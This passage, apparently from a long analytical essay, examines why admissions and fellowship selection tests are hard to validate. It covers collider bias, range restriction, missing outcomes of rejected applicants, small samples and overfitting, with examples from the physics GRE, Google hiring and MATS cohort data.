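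Undergraduate grades predicted PhD completion in all four samples (all students, Americans, American men and American women). The quantitative test did so in two, and the physics and verbal tests in none. Among Americans, students at the 90th percentile of the physics test had a completion probability only 7% higher than those at the 10th. The paper concluded that these scores identify future PhDs less well than committees assume, and that relying on them keeps out women and members of underrepresented minorities. The median physics score was 580 for American women and 650 for American men. The concern about exclusion is partly about values, and a better estimate of the test's validity would not settle it.

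Michael Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, argued that the paper contained several elementary statistical errors, including a bias like collider bias. Top programmes admit students for their GRE scores and for other strengths, such as research experience and letters, that the model left out. If two students in the same tier have very different GRE scores, the one with the lower score is therefore probably stronger in other ways. The model held tier constant, so it compared students within each tier and made the tests look less predictive than they are. Weissman also objected that the model included GRE scores that are correlated with each other. Each score can then look insignificant even if together they predict a good deal.

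In their *Response to comment* (2020), Miller, Zwickl and colleagues removed the tiers and instead let both the completion rate and the effect of the physics test vary by programme. The estimated effect of the test hardly changed, going from 0.005 to 0.0058 in log odds per percentile point (standard error 0.0031, P = 0.06). They took this as a sign that collider bias was minimal.

This does not answer the objection, because the new model measured each student's score against the average for their own programme and so still compared people whom the same committee had admitted. That conditions on admission more finely than the tiers did. The P value of 0.06 also does not mean that the test has no effect. On the central estimate, an 80-point difference in percentile would multiply the odds of finishing by about 1.6, and the 95% interval runs from no effect to a factor of about 2.6.

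The response also argued that range restriction was not a serious problem, because the middle half of the sample covered 43 percentile points on the physics test, compared with 49 among all physicists who took it. It put the sample's range on the quantitative test at about two-thirds of the range for all physics test-takers, but its own table gives 10 points against 22, which is less than half. Compensatory selection can also hide a correlation when scores are widely spread, as the NBA players show.

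The response contains evidence that supports Weissman on the overlap between tests. It compares several models using a measure of fit that penalises complexity, and treats a difference of six or more as substantial. Across all students, a model with undergraduate grades alone fitted worse than the published model by 7.6, so the GRE scores together helped predict who would finish. For American women, however, the model with grades alone fitted best.

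*Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021) extended the work to graduate grades, and Weissman's *Invalid Methods and False Answers* (2022) alleged major errors of causal inference in three papers from a leading physics education journal. The 2019 data show that the physics GRE only weakly predicts who will finish among students whom similar programmes have already accepted. But the data include nobody whom every programme rejected, so they do not show how well programmes would choose without the test.

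### Programming contests at Google

In a talk that circulated widely in 2015, Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job" there. He suggested that contest winners were used to finishing quickly and moving on, but that people did better at the job by being careful.

Erik Bernhardsson (2015), in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job*, offered a collider explanation for the negative correlation. In Bernhardsson's simulation, contest skill was mildly useful. The correlation among those hired was positive, at almost 0.2, when Google hired perfectly, but turned negative when Google gave contests too much weight. Bartholomew Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead for Google's contest, had first-hand experience of such overweighting. In *No,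 programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow described getting an internship at Google after a single phone interview, with a physics degree, a good contest result and no experience. Furrow added that the study counted anyone who mentioned a contest, including people who had done badly in one.

Norvig later withdrew the finding, writing that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and went away as more data came in. A reader of Arpa's blog on Codeforces, a site for contest programmers, copied out this correction. Norvig concluded that anyone who examines many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can make up a story about them. The collider explanation was such a story, since it accounted for a negative correlation that was probably chance. With suitable weights, it can explain almost any result, which makes it easy to invoke. Still, a correlation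 of zero among Google's employees would not show that contest results are useless in hiring.

### The MATS coding test

A similar puzzle appears at MATS, where applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took a standard coding assessment from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and, for those admitted, with mentors' ratings of their work. The intervals for the correlations below are approximate, because the usual formula uses only the correlation and the number of people.

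| Cohort | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | −0.11 | 57 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| Eighth | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | −0.18 | 70 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| Ninth | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 0.02 | 71 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. MATS called the lack of correlation a robust finding and significant evidence against using the test to score applicants. Its overall recommendation was to "drop or de-emphasize" the test.

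The combined interval leaves room for only a very weak positive relationship, so the scores are of little use for ranking people already admitted. But the test was meant to help choose among hundreds of applicants, and the AUCs suggest that it influenced that choice, or at least correlated with things that did. (MATS gave a score of zero to applicants it judged to have cheated, which may have raised the AUCs somewhat.) Compensatory selection hides a test's value under these conditions.

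A rough calculation shows how much it could hide. Suppose that MATS admitted the top 10% on some overall impression. AUCs of this size imply that the coding score correlated with that impression at around 0.45. What MATS should then see among its fellows depends on how well the overall impression predicts mentor ratings across the pool, which nobody knows:

| Correlation of overall impression with ratings, in the pool | A worthless coding test would show | A test with a validity of 0.20 in the pool would show |
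|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | −0.23 | 0.02 |

If MATS's selection is poor overall, the observed correlation of −0.09 is about what a worthless test would produce, and a validity of 0.20 is hard to reconcile with the data. If its selection is good, a worthless test should have shown a more negative correlation, and the best estimate of the coding test's validity in the pool is about 0.11, though sampling error allows anything from 0 to 0.23. Even then the test would not be strong, but it might deserve a small weight, so the data fit "de-emphasize" better than "drop".

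Mentors rated fellows on four dimensions. Coding scores had almost no correlation with ratings for research execution (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 in the three cohorts), but correlated negatively in every cohort with ratings for alignment with the programme's mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). We would expect this if MATS had let one strength compensate for another, admitting some people mainly because they could code and others mainly because they cared about AI safety. But strong coders may care less about AI safety regardless of how MATS selected fellows, and a few of the 12 correlations could be this large by chance.

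There is some evidence against this explanation. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fits regressions that include education, areas of expertise and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, central reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. Controlling for these should remove part of the distortion from selection, but the coding test's coefficient stayed small or negative. However, each regression had only 55 to 67 fellows and omitted the mentors' own impressions from interviews and work tests, which would also have influenced who was admitted.

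MATS used a different coding test for summer 2026. Among 676 applicants in mentor review, the test predicted whether a stream would rank them, with an AUC of 0.61. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the test to the composite score raised the AUC by only 0.011, with an interval that included zero. This is a reason to drop the test if the aim is to predict mentors' choices, but it doesn't show whether the test would help predict good research.

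MATS could check for compensation in its existing records by correlating the coding score with reviewers' scores for motivation and research experience, first across all applicants and then among fellows. If the correlations are near zero or positive across all applicants but clearly negative among fellows, compensation is occurring and the ratings understate the test's value. If they are about the same in both groups, the test is probably as weak as it looks. In future rounds, mentors could record a mark for every applicant they consider, including those they turn down, to provide the selection variable for Pearson's formula. The most direct evidence would be the later work of people who scored badly on the test and were otherwise ordinary applicants, but MATS rejected nearly all of them.

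## The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

A programme that wants to compare its selection scores with later performance has outcomes only for the applicants those scores helped to admit, because no mentor rates the work of rejected applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term *selective labels* for outcomes that exist only where an earlier human decision allowed them to. The standard example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person would fail to return.

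Rejected applicants' outcomes would be easier to estimate if selectors had relied only on recorded information. Outcomes are *missing at random* when, among applicants with the same record, those rejected would have done as well on average as those admitted. The programme could then use its fellows' outcomes to predict how rejected applicants with similar records would have done. But selectors also respond to things that nobody writes down, such as how someone handled a hard interview question.

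Suppose that 100 applicants have the same degree, test scores and references. Half of them interview well, and 60% of that half would succeed as fellows, compared with 20% of the other half. If the programme admits only people who interviewed well and keeps no interview marks, its data will show a 60% success rate for applicants with this record, although the true rate across all 100 is 40%. More years of the same data would not correct this error.

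De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the records contain everything the selectors considered. The usual correction gives extra weight to admitted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If a programme rejected everyone below a certain score, it has no admitted applicants in that range to weight.

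### Two kinds of missing outcome

A programme usually doesn't know what its rejected applicants did next, but it can find out by asking them or looking them up. Neither method can show what they would have done as fellows, because that never happened.

As before, A is the share of admitted people who succeed, A₀ is the share of them who would have succeeded without the programme, and R is the share of rejected people who succeed. Let R₁ be the share of rejected people who would have succeeded if admitted. A fair test of selection compares the two groups under the same conditions, so it needs either A and R₁ (everyone inside the programme) or A₀ and R (everyone outside it). Ordinary records and follow-up can supply only A from the first pair and, if the programme traces rejected applicants, R from the second. Admitting a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject would give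 an estimate of R₁. If the outcome measure is a mentor's rating, only the first comparison is possible, since people outside the programme have no mentor to rate them.

Some rejected applicants reapply and get in, which gives a partial view of R₁. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants in the summer 2026 round. But returning applicants have had time to improve, and the group excludes rejected applicants who gave up.

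### What the records show without assumptions

If a programme admits 8% of applicants and 60% of those succeed, the successful fellows make up 4.8% of the applicant pool. The programme can't observe how the rejected applicants would have done, so all of them might have failed or all might have succeeded. If it had admitted everyone, the success rate could have been anywhere from 4.8% to 96.8%. These limits are called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski. The gap between them equals the share of applicants rejected, here 92 percentage points, regardless of how many people apply.

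Assumptions narrow the bounds:

| Assumption about the rejected applicants | Success rate if everyone had been admitted |
|---|---|
| None | 5% to 97% |
| Between 10% and 70% of them would have succeeded | 14% to 69% |
| They would have done no better than those admitted | 5% to 60% |
| They would have done no better than those admitted, and no worse than they did outside, where 30% succeeded | 32% to 60% |

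The third row assumes that the selectors did at least as well as chance, which is part of what the programme wants to test. The last row is much more informative. It adds a follow-up of rejected applicants and the assumption that the fellowship would not have harmed their prospects on average, which is fairly easy to accept.

The bounds are just as wide when the programme tries to check whether a score predicts success. Suppose it admits 15% of applicants in the top half by score and 1% of those in the bottom half, and 60% of those admitted from each half succeed. If everyone had been admitted, the success rate could have been between 9% and 94% in the top half and between 1% and nearly 100% in the bottom half, so without assumptions the programme cannot tell which half would have done better.

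A selection program can learn more about a small change to its rules. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working with a company that wanted to automate decisions on small loans. The company could easily check a stricter system because it had repayment records for every loan that the system would have refused and a loan officer had approved. It had no repayment records for loans that the system would have approved and the officer had refused.

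A fellowship could apply the same reasoning to a new scoring rule. Suppose the old rule admitted 120 people and the new one would also admit 120, including 90 of the same people. If 54 of those 90 succeeded, the new rule's success rate would be between 45%, if all 30 newcomers failed, and 70%, if they all succeeded. This range is still wide, but it is far narrower than the range for the whole pool, and it shrinks as the two rules admit more of the same people.

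### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed estimating the influence of unrecorded factors from the pattern of admissions. The model has two equations. In a simple version with one recorded score, x, an applicant gets in if

c + v > 0

where c depends on the applicant's recorded information and v is everything else that swayed the selectors. Performance is

Y = a + bx + e

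where e is everything else that affects performance. The model assumes that v and e follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If impressions in interviews pick up real talent, ρ is positive.

The analyst first uses all applicants, including those rejected, to estimate c, which gives each person's chance of admission. The next step is to calculate, for each person admitted, the average v among people with that record who got in. This is the *inverse Mills ratio*, λ = φ(c)/Φ(c), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at c and Φ is the area to its left. For someone whose record gave them a 90% chance, λ is about 0.2. For someone with a 5% chance, it is about 2.1, because a person with such a weak record must have impressed the selectors in some other way. Finally, the analyst fits this equation to the people admitted:

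average Y = a + bx + ρσλ

Here σ is the standard deviation of e. Including λ accounts for the unrecorded strengths of people who got in despite a weak record, so b should describe the whole applicant pool. This correction addresses the same distortion from compensatory selection as before, but it no longer requires a record of everything the selectors considered.

The model replaces that record with assumptions. If the same information determines both c and the prediction of performance, the effect of λ can be separated from the effect of the score only because λ is curved. Over much of its range λ is nearly straight, so the estimates become unstable and depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. A better analysis needs something that affects admission but not performance. The number of places in a mentor's stream might qualify, since an applicant has a better chance of admission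 when there are six places than when there are two. But mentors with six fellows may also supervise each of them less, which could affect their performance.

Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, warned that such models are only as good as their assumptions about how selection happens. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in *Criminology* that used some form of Heckman's method, and found that researchers tended to apply it mechanically, without enough attention to how selection had happened. A fellowship could easily fit the model, but it would struggle to defend the result without a good explanation of why some applicants got in and similar ones did not.

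### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Researchers can observe some of the missing outcomes when decision-makers differ in strictness. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges face similar defendants, and the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would have jailed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this to test whether an algorithm could choose whom to release better than judges in New York City.

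In the 2018 paper, the most lenient group of judges released 82.9% of defendants. Suppose that a stricter group released 70%. The analyst uses the algorithm to rank the defendants released by the lenient judges by predicted risk, then counts the riskiest as jailed until only 70% of the original caseload remains free. The outcomes of everyone still free are known, because a judge released them. If fewer of them commit crimes or miss court than among the 70% released by the strict judges, the algorithm's selection is better. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method *contraction*. In one of the 2018 paper's simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed.

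Contraction tests whom to remove from a generously chosen group. To learn about people it normally rejects, a fellowship could instead look at the extra people admitted by a lenient reader. Suppose it assigns applications at random to two readers. The strict reader admits 10% of their pile, and 70% of those people succeed, so 7% of the pile are admitted and succeed. The lenient reader admits 20%, and 60% of those succeed, so the figure is 12%. If the lenient reader would have admitted everyone the strict one did, the extra 10% of applicants account for the extra 5 percentage points. People just below the strict reader's standard therefore succeed about 50% of the time, compared with 70% for those above it.

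Extending that 50% to all applicants takes a much stronger assumption. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers*, show that it works if readers differ in strictness but, on average, use unrecorded information in the same way. They consider this a strong assumption that may often fail. Without it, they calculate a lower and an upper limit for each decision-maker, then keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The gap between one decision-maker's limits equals the share of people whose outcomes are missing, so it is 17 percentage points for a judge who releases 83% of defendants and 80 points for a reader who admits 20% of applicants.

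The fellowship's mentors differ in leniency, as judges do, but they did not see similar applicants, because applicants chose their streams. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 46 streams. Even the most generous mentor ranked only 13 of about 60 applicants, turning away nearly four-fifths of them, and several mentors ranked none.

Mentors also train the people they choose, so a fellow's results depend partly on the mentor, whereas a judge who releases a defendant has no further part in whether that person comes back to court. If a lenient mentor's fellows do badly, the cause could be the selection or the supervision.

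The method would also be unreliable if mentors looked for different qualities, because the extra applicants a generous mentor chose would not be those a stricter one had narrowly rejected. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared 25 streams' rankings of their chosen applicants with the composite score. The correlations ran from −0.60 to 0.88, which MATS took as evidence that streams varied substantially. But most streams had ranked ten people or fewer, so chance would produce about as much spread even if every stream's ranking had the same weak underlying correlation with the composite. The differences between research areas are a better reason to expect mentors to look for different qualities, since interpretability (the study of how models work internally) calls for different skills from building safeguards.

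Human readers who screen applications but do not supervise fellows would be better suited to this method. A programme could assign applications to them at random and record who read each one. It would still learn mainly about applicants near the admission threshold, because later stages reject most of the people a lenient reader lets through.

### Validating a score against who was picked

Because performance data are so incomplete, evaluators may be tempted to use the selectors' decisions as the outcome instead. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* measures success mainly by whether at least one stream ranked an applicant, which it calls the cleanest sign that the process picked someone. This outcome is available within weeks for hundreds of people.

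The screening step accounts for much of the gap between the composite's two AUCs, 0.82 across the empirical-track pool and 0.68 among those who reached mentors. Figures from MATS for each fifth of the pool, by composite score, show the size of the effect:

| Composite score | Reached mentors | Ranked, as a share of all applicants | Ranked, as a share of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
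| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Third | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | nearly 100% | 28.7% | 29% |

Applicants in the highest fifth of composite scores were about 32 times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest fifth, but only about five times as likely among applicants who reached a mentor. Even that smaller difference is distorted, because low scorers who reached mentors had often come in by special routes and probably had strengths that the composite missed.

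Using selectors' choices in this way can make a mistake permanent. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* suggests rejecting everyone below about the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach mentor review, and says this would not drop "anyone who had a real chance". Its table does not support that claim, because mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third tenth, and a cut at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the analysis. Under such a rule, mentors would stop seeing low scorers, so there would be no further evidence that any of them were worth choosing.

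Evaluating the language model's advice to mentors raises a similar problem. The model recommended advancing or rejecting each applicant for each stream they chose. It had recommended advancing 97.7% of the people whom streams went on to rank, but it recommended advancing 91% of all applicants, so random recommendations at that rate would have done almost as well. MATS also describes the model's rejections as highly accurate because streams ranked fewer than 1% of those people. But streams ranked only 2.8% of applicants overall, so nearly any group of rejections would look accurate. Mentors also saw the recommendations before deciding, so some of the agreement may come from mentors following the advice.

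The research-taste test is more promising, but the evidence for it is of the same kind. Applicants to some streams assessed a hypothetical research direction, and MATS graded their answers. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted which of 393 test-takers were ranked with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for those people. Streams ranked 47% of those whom MATS graded as exceeding expectations and 12% of those graded below expectations. The test's scores were almost unrelated to the composite (a correlation of 0.03), so it probably measures something different. MATS reports that adding the test to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.095.

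The test's AUC compares test-takers only with one another. Their composite scores were higher than other applicants' in mentor review, but this doesn't imply that the AUC was inflated, contrary to MATS's conclusion. A bigger concern is that streams asked for the test and may have used the results in their rankings, in which case the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test. MATS had no mentor ratings of the 2026 fellows, so it could not check whether people who did well on the test went on to do good research.

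A programme could learn more from applicants admitted to mentor review by exception, because they include some whom the score would have excluded. MATS let 14 people through for scoring in the top 10% on the coding test, and streams ranked five of them (36%, interval 16% to 61%). MATS judged that this route added clear value, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally.

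This is a poor comparison. Those 14 had an average composite of 0.06, far below the 1.78 average of people MATS rejected at that stage, so something was probably wrong with their scores or with how MATS chose the group. The coding-test exceptions averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone in mentor review. Streams ranked 19% of that wider group, which is within the interval for the exceptions. Another 118 people got through on the language model's recommendation, and streams ranked 11% of them.

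The most interesting exceptions were 14 people from a separate training programme run by one of the mentors. They had not passed the composite stage, yet eight were ranked, almost the same rate as among the trainees who had passed (five of nine). MATS wrote that the composite had correctly identified the 14 as below the bar, but this judges the composite by its own scores. The mentor may have known things about them that no rubric captured, or may simply have preferred people already familiar from the training. Ratings of their later work could help distinguish these explanations, but eight people are too few to settle the question.

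Agreement with selectors would be useful evidence if their judgement were known to predict performance very well. Suppose that a score correlates with the selectors' judgement at p, and the judgement correlates with performance at q. The score's correlation with performance must then lie within

pq ± √[(1 − p²)(1 − q²)]

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.3, the score's correlation could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98. The extremes are unlikely, but zero is entirely possible. The correlation is certain to be positive only if p² + q² is greater than 1, which would require p to be above 0.95 when q is 0.3.

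Tuning a score to match selectors more closely therefore doesn't necessarily improve it. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* recalculated the weights to best predict rankings. The AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.71, with widely overlapping intervals, and the weight on machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. Removing that weight is an improvement if engineering skill matters less than MATS thought. But if mentors undervalue the skill, the new score would reproduce their mistake and screen out good engineers whose success might have revealed it.

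MATS has one comparison that relies less on mentors' preferences. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, the composite correlated at only 0.05 with their results (interval −0.17 to 0.26). By that point, nearly all selection had favoured applicants with high composites, so range restriction could be masking a useful relationship. The test also measures work that applicants actually did, but not success in a research career.

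## What small cohorts can and cannot show

Range restriction and missing outcomes would distort a validation study of any size, and fellowships also have few people to study. Even MATS has both coding scores and mentor ratings for only 57 to 71 fellows in each of three cohorts. In groups that small, chance alone can make a useful test look worthless, or the reverse.

### Power and intervals

A correlation is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level if, when the true correlation is zero, a result at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a true correlation of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

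The usual calculation first converts the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On this scale, the sampling error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n people. The number needed for 80% power is then

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]²

A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

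| True correlation among the people studied | People needed for 80% power | Power with 60 people | Power with 120 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 29 | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.30 | 85 | 65% | 92% |
| 0.22 | 160 | 39% | 68% |
| 0.12 | 540 | 15% | 26% |

Range restriction moves a study down this table. If a programme admits the top 8% of its pool, a correlation of 0.50 in the pool falls to about 0.22 among those admitted, and the number of people needed rises from 29 to 160. A correlation of 0.30 falls to about 0.12, and the number needed rises from 85 to 540. Schmidt, Hunter and Urry made this general point about hiring research in *Statistical power in criterion-related validation studies* (1976). According to *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction*, indirect restriction generally requires substantially smaller samples than Schmidt, Hunter and Urry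 gave for direct restriction.

A confidence interval is more informative than a statement of whether a result is significant. If 60 fellows show a correlation of 0.22, the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.45, so the selection test could be useless or very good. With 60 people, only a correlation above about 0.25 counts as significant. If the true correlation is 0.12, any significant positive result will therefore be at least double the true value. A programme that publishes only its significant findings will exaggerate how well its selection test works.

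Choosing between two tests is harder still. If one test correlates at 0.30 with later ratings, the other correlates at 0.15, and the two are uncorrelated with each other, a programme would need over 600 fellows for an 80% chance of showing that the first is the better predictor.

Hiring psychologists once found that small studies of the same test gave very different results at different employers, and many concluded that a test's validity depended on the workplace. Schmidt and colleagues (1993) argued that these researchers had not understood sampling error, which would make results vary widely even if the true validity were the same everywhere. They added that significance tests do not remove the problem.

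### Three attempts at validation

The 87 applicants in the MATS data who took an outside engineering test show how little a sample of that size can establish. The test was a five-hour take-home exercise for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly, and its design owed nothing to MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the results with seven application scores:

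| Application score | Rank correlation with the engineering test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Coding test | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.36 |
| Software engineering | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Research skills (43 people) | −0.07 | −0.34 to 0.24 |
| Soft skills | −0.09 | −0.29 to 0.12 |
| Mathematics | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.05 |

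MATS called this its cleanest external check and reported a null result, but warned that the sample was small and the range restriction severe. That warning deserves more weight than the null result, because a study of 87 people has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.30 or more. If earlier selection had halved the spread of composite scores, a correlation of 0.30 in the applicant pool would appear as about 0.16 here, well inside the interval, and one of 0.50 would appear as about 0.28, just outside it. The result is therefore some evidence against a very strong composite but hardly any against a moderately good one.

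MATS also calculated how well each score predicted an above-median result on the engineering test. Two of the seven AUCs, for mathematics (0.34) and soft skills (0.39), have intervals entirely below 0.5, which would suggest that applicants who scored better on those did worse on the test. But the rank correlations for the same two scores are compatible with zero, and the two AUCs are among 14 estimates from one group of people. If all 14 true relationships were zero and the estimates were independent, there would be an even chance of at least one false positive. MATS made no overall correction for the number of comparisons in its 31 analyses and relied on whether findings recurred across cohorts, which is sensible but can't be applied to this test because it has only one cohort.

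Student groups have tried the same exercise with even fewer people. Yale's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, runs an introductory fellowship of readings and discussions. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the 15 or so with the highest totals got in each time. The organisers later ranked each cohort's fellows by how involved they became, from those who dropped out to those who went on to lead the group.

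| Cohort | People interviewed | Rank correlation of interview score and involvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organisers concluded they had no evidence that the people they admitted were better than those they rejected, and decided to admit everyone above a basic standard while they had room. Readers objected that the organisers had studied only high scorers, so range restriction could have hidden a real relationship. The organisers accepted this for some cohorts but replied that in the spring rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed.

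Both sides were partly right. If each cohort had 15 fellows, combining the four gives a correlation of about −0.05, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.23. Admitting half of the people interviewed would shrink a correlation of 0.37 among all interviewees to about 0.23 among those admitted, so the interviews could have been moderately good predictors. Sackett and colleagues' average of 0.19 for unstructured interviews is consistent with these results, while their 0.42 for structured interviews is slightly too high. The group's decision was still reasonable because interviews took a lot of time and adding a place in a discussion group requires few resources. The same reasoning would not apply to a research fellowship that pays stipends and has few mentors.

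The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics analysed its own fellowship and reported moderate success. It had rejected about 60% of applicants, using written applications and online group interviews in which four to six people discussed a problem while a facilitator took notes. Fellows whose total application score was one standard deviation higher performed, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations better overall. Overall performance combined involvement and the quality of a fellow's contributions to discussions. The total score accounted for about 35% of the variation in performance, but the result was significant only at the 10% level.

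The two groups' results are more similar than they seem, because the total score at LSE also had no correlation with involvement, the outcome Yale used. The LSE score did predict discussion quality, but mainly through the interviews, which were themselves discussions. Facilitators judged both the interviews and the later discussions, so some of the agreement between the two ratings may reflect what they liked in a speaker. Neither study had enough people to establish whether its interviews worked.

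### Overfitting

The LSE group also split the total score into the interview and five written qualities, and used a regression to set the weights. R², the share of variation explained, rose from 0.35 to 0.69. The group took this as evidence that it had been weighting its criteria badly, but a regression with many predictors and few people will also raise R² by fitting noise, which is called *overfitting*.

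If k predictors have nothing to do with the outcome, a regression on n people will still produce an average R² of

k/(n − 1)

Each added predictor lets the regression fit more of the chance variation in the sample. The significance levels LSE reported suggest a sample of between 10 and 20 fellows. Adding five useless predictors to a regression with an R² of 0.35 would raise it to about 0.76 with 10 people, or 0.53 with 20. The rise to 0.69 is therefore no evidence that the new weights are better.

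MATS fitted similar regressions of mentor ratings on application features in three cohorts. For the seventh cohort it apparently used five predictors: the coding score, education, and separate counts of the skills an applicant was familiar with, practised in and expert in. For the eighth and ninth it added four scores from human reviewers, making nine predictors. The table compares the MATS results with what chance would produce.

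| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | Average R² from useless predictors | Adjusted R² | Expected R² for new fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Eighth | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Ninth | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.04 |

Adjusted R² is 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1). It estimates how much the predictors could explain if someone knew the ideal weights. The last column estimates how well the weights from this cohort would predict ratings for new people. Its formula is the same, except that the subtracted term is also multiplied by (n + k + 1)/n. A negative value there means that giving every fellow the average rating would be more accurate than using the weights.

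The seventh cohort's result is what chance would produce. The ninth cohort's regression as a whole is not significant at the 5% level, and MATS could not safely use its weights to choose the next cohort. Only the eighth cohort's regression is clearly better than chance. MATS summarised all three by writing that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings. This contradicts two of its own figures, though it is true of the adjusted ones. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 and 58 fellows for the first two regressions instead of 57 and 67.

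A simpler comparison in MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* holds up better. It used only the four human review scores, which had an R² of 0.16 among 86 fellows in the eighth cohort and 0.18 among 59 in the ninth, compared with about 0.05 and 0.07 expected by chance. Both results are statistically significant, and both have an adjusted R² of 0.12, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. That is respectable among people who have already passed a selective process. The data cannot show which of the four scores matters most.

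In the same comparison, three counts of skills that a language model extracted from CVs had R² values of 0.05 and 0.06, close to what chance would produce. MATS rightly warned against treating this as evidence against its newer scoring system, because it had not run the full system on the older applications.

MATS also recommended keeping the review of applicants' publication records, partly because it helped predict who would publish after the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts of 21 to 87 fellows. But MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to fit it. If these models had the same numbers of predictors as before, a rough calculation suggests that predictors unrelated to publication would have produced AUCs of 0.70 to 0.89. The reported intervals all exclude 0.5, but that is the wrong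 benchmark for a model tested on the data used to fit it. MATS acknowledged that the figures were probably optimistic, but they may not be evidence of any predictive power.

A programme can avoid much of this by fitting its weights on some cohorts and testing them on another. It can also set the weights before it sees any outcomes, since weights chosen without the data cannot overfit it.

### When a few people produce most of the value

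Correlations and average ratings describe how a selection method performs across a whole cohort, so they can miss most of what matters if one or two fellows later produce most of the cohort's valuable research. After the summer 2023 MATS programme, a MATS staff member thought it plausible that one to five people accounted for most of its impact.

If 1% of the people a programme admits will do exceptional work, a cohort of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If a better selection method doubles the rate to 2%, the chance of none is still 30%. If each method selected one cohort of 60, the better method would produce more exceptional fellows only about half of the time. The two would tie 31% of the time, and the worse method would come out ahead 18% of the time. Reliably telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 fellows per method, or 19 cohorts of 120.

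Mentor ratings are poorly suited to identifying outstanding fellows. MATS's ratings average above 7 out of 10, so even an outstanding fellow must score less than 3 points above the mean. Rank correlations have the same limitation, because they treat the gap between first and second place like the gap between any other two adjacent ranks. Citations and other uncapped measures have the opposite problem, because one famous paper can determine the whole correlation.

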